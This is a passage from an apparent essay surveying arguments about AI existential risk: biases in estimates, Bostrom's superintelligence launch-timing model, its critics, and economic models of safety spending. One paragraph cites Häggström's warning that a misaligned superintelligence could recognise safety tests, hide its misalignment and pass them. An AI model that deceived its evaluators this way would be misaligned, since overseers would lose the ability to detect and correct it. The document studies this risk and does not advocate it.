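Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a more careful form of doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative, expect rapid improvement to continue and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they doubt that it will lead to superintelligence or a sudden remaking of society. They argue that the pace of AI's effects depends less on its capability than on people and organisations, which change slowly. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended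 ones where it can't. They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

This position holds up fairly well against the mathematical results of 2026, because a computer can check a proof, whereas nobody can run and score a million practice attempts at taking over a country. The worried side has two answers. First, slow-moving hospitals limit how much good AI does in medicine, but they don't slow down a system that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Second, AI companies have changed their habits fastest, and their product is more capable AI. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is even roughly right, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy is not holding back the development of more capable AI, which is the step that matters most.

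### Is intelligence itself a bad bet?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, is more pessimistic than most people who worry about AI, and his reason is unusual. He argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have lasted several billion. When an asteroid strike wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small and able to eat many kinds of food. Intelligence isn't among the traits that palaeontologists credit for their survival. Among living mammals, species with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction. Humans took roughly 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons.

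Klotz concludes that intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. If so, even a well-aligned AGI would be dangerous, because some of the danger comes from intelligence itself.

The argument depends on a flawed reference class, the set of cases it treats as comparable. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are on the list because they survived. Most species without general intelligence are extinct, so a fair test would compare extinction rates instead of picking the longest survivors. The argument also compares one species with whole groups of species. Horseshoe crabs as a group should be compared with something like the mammals, which have been around for over 200 million years.

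The evidence on brain size also applies poorly to AI. Large-brained mammals are vulnerable because they have long pregnancies and small litters, and software has neither. Cyanobacteria are an awkward example because a mindless organism can also upset the conditions that life depends on. They filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which may have poisoned much of the life that existed then.

That leaves only one generally intelligent species to judge from, and Klotz himself says its 300,000-year record is too short. He also admits that no animal so far has been clever enough to deflect an asteroid, but that a more intelligent one might be. The remaining evidence is that humans acquired the means to destroy themselves very soon after acquiring advanced technology. This supports caution about powerful inventions in general, as von Neumann urged, but it doesn't show whether adding machine intelligence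 would make our situation worse or help us escape it.

### Biases towards calm and towards alarm

When estimates differ this much, each side may be tempted to explain the other's by psychology. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" is the classic attempt to apply experiments on human error to judgments about extinction. It cites a study of scope neglect, in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000, and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to the image of one oily bird rather than to the number of birds, eight billion deaths may not feel much worse to them than eight million.

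Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare a world with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and one where it kills everyone. Most thought that going from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than going from 80% dead to everyone dead, and only about 23% thought extinction uniquely bad. That share rose to about half when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when survival would have led to a utopia. People may have been overlooking the future more than deciding that it doesn't matter, though some philosophers hold that it doesn't.

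Motivated reasoning is the habit of judging evidence by what one wants to be true. Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a real road-accident lawsuit, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid them to settle. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. An engineer with shares in an AI company and someone who has built a career on warning against AI both read the evidence on AI risk already knowing which side they are on.

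Overconfidence is also a reason to doubt both very low and very high estimates of the risk, such as 0.12% and 99%. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students to give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of unfamiliar quantities, and about 43% of the true values fell outside those ranges.

Other biases push estimates of the risk upward. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher figure, although adding a detail can't make an event more likely. Detailed scenarios of an AI takeover can lead people into the same error, which might explain why researchers gave a higher median estimate when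 the question mentioned loss of control.

How people are asked to state a probability can matter even more. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events. The effect on experts is probably smaller, since most have already thought about the risk, but nobody knows by how much.

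Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs simply because it is current. A study by Raymond Hartman and colleagues found it among electricity customers in California. Some had reliable service at a high price, while others had frequent power cuts but paid less. When they could choose, around 60% of each group preferred the service they already had, and hardly any of those with frequent power cuts wanted the more reliable, more expensive service.

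Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias. An opponent of more capable AI who would also hate to lose today's models needs to explain why the current level of capability is about right.

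A reasonable reply to the test is that past some level of capability people might no longer be able to correct a system's mistakes, so increasing capability carries a danger that reducing it does not. Bostrom and Ord allow for replies of this kind, since the test only shifts the burden of proof. The 2023 survey included a version of the test for the speed of AI progress. Asked what pace would make them most hopeful, 35% of researchers chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current pace, which suggests little attachment to the status quo. It is also unclear which side status quo bias favours, because someone who thinks of AI development as the normal course of events will see a ban as the drastic change.

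In laboratory studies of bias, researchers can tell that an answer is mistaken because they know the truth or have two answers that can't both be right. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can compare an estimate with it. The biases push estimates in opposite directions by unknown amounts, and each side can list the ones that affect its opponents. A person's motive is a good reason to trust their unsupported word less, but their argument has to be judged on its merits. LeCun has spent his career building AI, and Yampolskiy has spent much of his arguing that it can't be controlled, but neither fact is evidence about whether AI capability will arrive gradually.

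## Is the gamble worth taking for people alive today?

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, but we can ask how likely it would have to be to make building superintelligence a bad bet. For people alive today, that probability may be surprisingly high. They will otherwise all die, most within a few decades, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent that.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the most detailed case of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die without it, as about 170,000 people already do every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation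 might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many years of better health. The patient's situation differs from Russian roulette, to which critics often compare building AI, because a roulette player is healthy and could put the gun down.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Human extinction therefore counts as eight billion deaths, with no allowance for generations who would never be born. Bostrom doesn't claim this view is the whole of ethics. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

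### How high the risk could be

The simplest choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom estimates that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

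Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

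Bostrom's general rule uses the mortality hazard, a person's chance of dying per year. This is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and quality of life is q₀ before and q₁ after. Launching is better if x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀). If life also became twice as good, the 97% limit would rise to 98.6% and the 33% limit to 66.7%.

This calculation values a year of life in the thirtieth century as highly as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones, allows for that. As an illustration, take a rate of 3%. Discounting shrinks the weight of later years in the same way as the risk of not living to see them, so we can add the two rates together. Remaining life is then worth 1/(0.03 + hazard) years:

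- Without superintelligence, 1/(0.03 + 0.025) ≈ 18.2 discounted years.
- With it, 1/(0.03 + 0.0007) ≈ 32.6 discounted years.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit falls from 97% to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%, because most of those 1,400 years count for almost nothing. Even immortality would raise it only to about 45%. But 3% is a rather high rate for someone hoping to live for centuries, since a year of life a century from now would count for only a twentieth of a year today.

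### When to launch

A choice between launching advanced AI now and never launching it leaves out the option of launching later. Waiting gives safety work time to lower the risk of the launch, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom assumes the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, so each year of waiting removes fewer percentage points than the last. Waiting another year makes sense as long as it lowers people's chance of dying from the launch by more than it raises their chance of dying before a successful one.

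Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, only 1.25% of people die because of the wait, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

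Bostrom gives these delays for life-years without discounting:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
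| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The top row follows from the assumptions, even though it looks mad. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting only adds deaths. The choice is then between building now and never building, and building now is better because the 80% risk is below the 97% limit. Very fast safety progress also favours short delays, because the work is soon done. Delays are longest when progress falls between these extremes.

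Many of these delays are probably too short because they assume too high a death rate. A 2.5% chance of dying each year would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, because most people are not close to death. At that rate, the first year of waiting in the 20% example would lose about 0.6 points and still gain 2. Waiting would make sense until the risk had fallen to about 7%, which would take around ten years instead of eight months. The right delay would be a little shorter than that, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The correction also matters less if life after the launch is much better, because then even people who survive the delay lose something by waiting.

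Bostrom makes the model more realistic in several ways. A 3% discount rate usually lengthens the recommended delays. In one case, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the advice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the advice changes back to launching now.

Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns to extra years, basing the strength of this effect on studies in health economics. Ten more years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390, and few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. With all three refinements and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8.4 years, and launching then still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. With a starting risk of 5%, the median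 estimate in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the best delay in the same version of the model is never much longer than seven months.

### Why hurry first and pause later

The timing model assumes that AGI already exists and only has to be launched. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody has AGI, and safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. In the second, AGI exists but its makers delay its full deployment. Researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects rapid safety progress at first, which he calls a "safety windfall", and slower progress later. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

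If AGI already exists in this scenario, the best pause before launch is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. A month of delay leads to about the same number of deaths whenever it comes, but a month spent with the finished system improves safety more. It is therefore better to build AGI quickly and delay its launch, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would otherwise take 20 years and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, he calculates that a decision-maker who controlled both phases should build it immediately, if that were possible, and launch it 1.3 years later.

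The case for hurrying depends on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has measured. The pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years each end when one of his assumed stages does, so their lengths mostly reflect the schedule he chose. The windfall is also modest, since 1.3 years of work in this scenario roughly halves the risk, from 50% to about 26% at launch. A single developer may be unable to wait even 1.3 years, because Bostrom puts the leader's advantage at a few months. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, and he declines to recommend any particular policy.

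The slogan may already support the pause rather than more hurrying, if the unreleased models that worry staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough to AGI.

A fixed launch date ignores anything people learn during the pause. In another version of the model, the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing a test at the very start would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and failing would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is now a rule for deciding when to launch based on the test results. In the scenario above, a system that truly starts at 1% launches after 1.4 years on average, and one that starts at 99% after 8.9 years.

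Testing can make the launch earlier and slightly riskier. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the third stage, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off, because they wait less for systems that keep passing their tests.

These tests give accurate results, which real ones might not. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment, and says there is growing evidence that current models are beginning to show the situational awareness it would need to do so. A system that recognised the tests could pass them all, and following the rule would then mean launching it early. Bostrom stresses that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

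### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, when the risk is still 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until it is 13%. The person with 10 years left is likely to die before benefiting from the safety work.

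People who are poor or miserable have a different reason to hurry, because they lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries also have less time to wait, because although they are younger on average, they die younger and on balance have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Their view favours an earlier launch, because many of the people whose interests get extra weight are old, sick or poor. The result could go the other way if we count the old as better off because they have already had more life. Bostrom tests this idea with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim to the dose merely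 for having lived less so far.

A stronger challenge is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view superintelligence has less to offer, the old have little at stake, and the young could lose the normal lifespan they would otherwise probably have had, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom replies that long life seems unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

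The study suggests that old people value their time, but it also counts against another part of Bostrom's case. A patient who won't give up more than one month in twelve for excellent health values a year of their present life at no less than eleven twelfths of a healthy one. That is hard to reconcile with versions of the model in which life after the launch is two or ten times as good, unless most of the improvement comes from something other than health.

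The argument based on giving priority to the worst off also assumes that they would get the treatments. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but his paper does not examine the question.

### What people want besides a longer life

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write. Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. Kulveit thinks the planner in Bostrom's surgery analogy schedules the operation without regard to what the patient prefers.

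Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the decision and that the calculation could inform it. He agreed that people have such wishes. He suggested that AI might satisfy the wish for understanding by explaining things better, and said that most technology is already a mystery to most people. He cited the paper's argument that concerns for family roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off.

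That last reply is a substantial concession. Concern for relatives may cancel out, but no equally common opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to survive. People alive today have this wish, so there is some reason to count it even if we consider only them.

Another commenter, Oliver, compared Bostrom's standard to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others die as a result. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already warned that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. But the comparison is unfair to Bostrom, who counts every living person equally. Oliver's better example is that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. The basic formula would have ruled out medieval elixirs, because it requires a chance of success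 above about 3% and none came close to that. But a generation with a one-in-ten chance would have had to take the gamble, and we would probably not exist.

Bostrom answered that real societies use an even narrower standard, since voters care little about people in other countries and governments spend far more on the living than on the distant future. Few people in the survey by Schubert and colleagues thought extinction uniquely bad without prompting, which gives this some support. Oliver replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe.

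Häggström thinks most people would find the bargain absurd. If they were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would question the asker's judgment rather than name a figure, even one as low as 1%. He gives no survey evidence for this, and people's first reaction to a strange question may change. But anyone who defends the gamble by saying that people are confused about what they really want is proposing to overrule them for their own good. Häggström rejects that kind of paternalism when it carries a large chance of killing everyone, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

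The model can include part of this reluctance. Without discounting, Bostrom's diminishing returns imply that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. That seems far too bold for most people. If someone would accept at most 10%, the same kind of formula lowers the limit for a life of 1,400 years from 97% to about 42%. This is still far above 1%, so either people are even more reluctant than that or they are protecting something other than their own years.

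Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks of it as one faction in a "moral parliament" and considers its demands worth working out separately. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom publish reckless advice while disowning it. The charge seems only partly fair, since Bostrom has written several papers from the opposite standpoint and philosophers often explore views they don't fully hold. However, as Oliver pointed out, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without qualification. A reader who remembered only that sentence would think Bostrom had shown much more than he has.

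### Would superintelligence deliver the benefits?

All these calculations assume that a successful launch brings enormous benefits. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter from Stellenbosch University, argues that we have little reason to expect them. It mainly criticizes the proposal to build AI as fast as possible, even if this does some damage to the climate, in the hope that superintelligence will then repair it.

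Like the writer in Persuasion, the chapter rejects the idea of intelligence as a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities, each useful in its own setting. A machine with every possible ability might solve any problem that has a solution, but could take too long to help. A more limited machine might be quick enough but lack the one ability the problem requires. Problems like poverty and climate change are also hard because huge numbers of people would have to act against their short-term interests. There may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time.

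The chapter's doubts about what AI can do are much less convincing now that a mathematician has used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Its point about coordination is stronger, but it applies less to ageing than to the climate. Curing Alzheimer's disease is mainly a problem in biology, and few people would need persuading to accept the cure. Bostrom's argument could still hold even if superintelligence did nothing about poverty.

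Bostrom says that treatments from systems just short of AGI would need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Yet in his model, a successful launch lowers everyone's mortality at once. Superintelligence would presumably find treatments faster, but it would still have to find out whether they were safe for people, and someone would have to make and deliver billions of doses.

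### Which assumptions matter most

The table applies the simple now-or-never rule to several versions of success. The undiscounted figures are Bostrom's, except in the rows on slow treatments and uncertain access. All the other figures are illustrations that use the same method.

| If the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
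| People can expect 1,400 more years | 97% | 44% |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| The same as the first row, but treatments take ten years to arrive | 96% | 31% |
| The same as the first row, but a person has only an even chance of getting them | 94% | 28% |
| People can expect only 60 more years | 33% | 15% |

Without discounting, the figure of 1,400 years outweighs almost everything else, and only a much smaller gain in lifespan would change the result. With discounting, the other doubts start to matter, but every limit in the table is still well above the median AI researcher's estimate of 5%. Someone who accepts that estimate and cares only about the lives of people now living would have to change several assumptions at once before "never" became the better choice. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster is almost certain would refuse the gamble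 in every discounted case.

The table's limits are also based on the assumption that a failed launch would kill everyone quickly. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than these limits. That is true only if the survivors would have lives worth living. If they faced permanent servitude or worse, failure would be worse for them than death, and the limits would be too high.

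Bostrom's main calculations compare building superintelligence with never building it, and assume that without it people would go on dying at today's rate. That assumption matters more than any of the numbers in the table. If ordinary medicine, or the tool AI that Aguirre favours, could also extend lives to 1,400 years, longevity would be no reason to accept any risk from superintelligence. Bostrom makes a similar point about smaller breakthroughs. He suggests that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI to become safer. Fewer people would die during that wait than in ten years at today's rate.

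He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, and works through its consequences without estimating its likelihood. In the scenario with the safety windfall and a starting risk of 50%, if mortality fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% would lengthen it further, to 14.9 years. Similarly, a patient whose heart disease had become treatable with pills would still have reasons to consider the operation, but could wait for a much better surgeon.

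## How does the answer change when future generations count?

Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out everyone who isn't alive yet. On the impersonal view, which counts people who may or may not come to exist, the loss of all later generations is part of the harm of extinction, and probably the largest part.

Bostrom himself made the best-known case for this view long before *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he estimated how many people the stars could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it then means more than ten trillion potential lives are lost.

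Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than haste, even though delay wastes some of what the galaxies offer. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of that, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add ten million years on average, enough to justify a delay of that length.

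The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that the good in them adds up, and that good things don't count for much less just because they come later. Bostrom also noted that speed becomes much more important if only existing people matter. His 2026 paper develops that part of the earlier argument without reversing the rest.

### The best time to launch

Even if a small gain in safety is worth a ten-million-year wait, humanity may not survive that long. A nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy it first, and a successful superintelligence might prevent that. Binder's 2021 model weighs the risk of building superintelligence against the risk of another catastrophe during the wait.

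Suppose a launch today would destroy humanity with probability p₀, and safety research lowers that risk at a rate k, so that after T years it is p = p₀e^(−kT). Until the launch, humanity also faces a background hazard m, the yearly chance that something else destroys it. After a successful launch it is safe. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, and the chance of that is

S(T) = e^(−mT) × (1 − p₀e^(−kT)).

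Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of kp. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard m, which makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, and the chance of that is 1 − p. The best moment comes when the two effects are equal:

kp = m(1 − p), which means p = m/(k + m).

If the risk is above this limit, humanity should wait, and if it is below, humanity should launch.

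With a starting risk of 20%, safety progress of 5% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the limit is 0.001/0.051, or about 2%. The risk takes 46 years to fall that far.

The same formula applies to one living person who wants to reach the world after a successful launch and places no value on the years before it. The relevant hazard is that person's chance of dying, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts at 2.5% a year. The limit becomes 0.025/0.075, or 33%. The starting risk is already below that, so the person should want a launch today.

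At the world's actual death rate of about 0.8%, the limit is 14%, and the best delay is about seven years. The table shows the effect of each delay.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Humanity survives | A living person benefits (2.5% hazard) | A living person benefits (0.8% hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| In 7 years | 14% | 86% | 72% | 81% |
| In 46 years | 2% | 94% | 31% | 68% |

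The last column ignores ageing, so it is somewhat optimistic for the long delay. Two people can accept the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress and still disagree about whether to launch now or wait 46 years, because they differ over whose survival the formula should measure.

### Two rates nobody knows

The background hazard of 0.1% is more a convention than a measurement. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) also uses it, following the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work. The paper cites an estimate that natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Almost all of the 0.1% must therefore come from human inventions, whose history is too short to estimate a rate from.

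The best delay is very sensitive to this number. With the other figures unchanged, it is about 180 years if only natural catastrophes threaten humanity, 92 years at a hazard of 0.01%, 46 years at 0.1%, and less than four years at 1%. So someone who takes the impersonal view but thinks the world is already extremely dangerous could be in nearly as much of a hurry as someone who cares only about the living. But the danger justifies that hurry only if humanity would not recover from it, so a nuclear war that killed half the world's people wouldn't necessarily count towards m.

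The rate of safety progress is no better known. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much can depend on that rate. It uses a much more pessimistic scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A regulator promises to keep the risk to roughly 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year.

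Without new safety knowledge, the final system's risk would be about 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take an estimated 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy could keep both promises. The estimate comes from the group's judgments, and the regulator would have to make the promises before learning whether the estimate was right.

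### How much risk is prosperity worth?

The timing rule treats all surviving futures as equally good, so it offers no way to weigh greater wealth against the risk. Jones (2023) weighs the two in *The A.I. Dilemma* by asking how long society should use AI if it raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society can stop at any point and keep what it has gained.

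Another year of advanced AI is worthwhile as long as the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life is less than the growth in income. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. At a risk of 1%, the yearly loss is worth 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain in income. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, so they should stop using advanced AI when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

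How long people should continue depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If the risk is 2% a year, however, they should never start, because the loss is worth 12% of consumption from the outset. Jones calls the two yearly risks "completely made up", and switching from one to the other changes the answer from 40 years to none.

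Many economists think the value of extra money falls faster than that as people get richer. In one such formula, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is income as a multiple of today's, and death counts as zero. Wellbeing is 6 now and stays below 7 however rich people become. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

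In this version, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Moving immediately from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven if incomes would not otherwise grow. But Jones assumes that incomes would grow by 2% a year without AI. That growth would take people much of the way to 7 anyway, so the maximum justified risk falls to 7%.

Longer lives change this result far more than money does. Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt AI, and compares adopting it with never doing so. Without AI, 1% of people die each year. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

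| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Faster, as in the formula above | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| Faster still | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

Additional wealth matters less the richer people already are, but a person who avoids dying of cancer gains the same thing that a person killed by AI loses. Medical benefits can therefore justify a large risk even when gains in wealth can't.

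More concern for the future lowers the limit from 7% to 3% in the middle row if AI brings infinite wealth but no medical progress. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%. The model fixes the number of births per person, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones points out that even with a constant number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan would double the number of people alive at any time, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that.

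So the impersonal view doesn't always favour caution. But the 91% result is hard to take seriously as advice because it rests on the same assumption as Bostrom's now-or-never rule, that the death rate would never fall without AI. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for such pauses and, with a coding error corrected, shows that pausing is best in some cases.

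### How much should we spend on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

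Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. If only people alive today count, Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of its output on reducing the risk each year for the ten years. If one future generation of the same size also counts, the figure rises to 29.5%. In ten million simulations that vary the assumptions but count only people alive today, the average is 8.1%, and the best amount is zero in a third of them.

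These shares seem too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as if they were one. If all ten years are counted and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. It rises to about 5% of output if one future generation also counts, or to about 8% if only the living count but the risk is 5%, the median estimate of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed.

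Even after this correction, concern for people alive today is enough to justify large spending on safety if the risk is as high as researchers think. Shulman and Thornley defend a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on prevention. They think appeals to the vast future would justify too much, including extreme sacrifices by the present generation to reduce the risk, which a democratic government can't adopt as policy. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a rational individual would devote substantial resources to safety, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

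### Could faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology as a whole is often not the safe choice, even though slowing down has looked safe so far. Some risks come from living with what people have already invented. If the world stopped all progress today and still faced a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. It would need to reach a safer state to have any hope of a long future, and getting there sooner would mean fewer dangerous years.

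Wealth could also reduce the risk. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income, while richer ones have more to lose and can more easily afford protection. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves in economics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health as a sign that such a shift happens.

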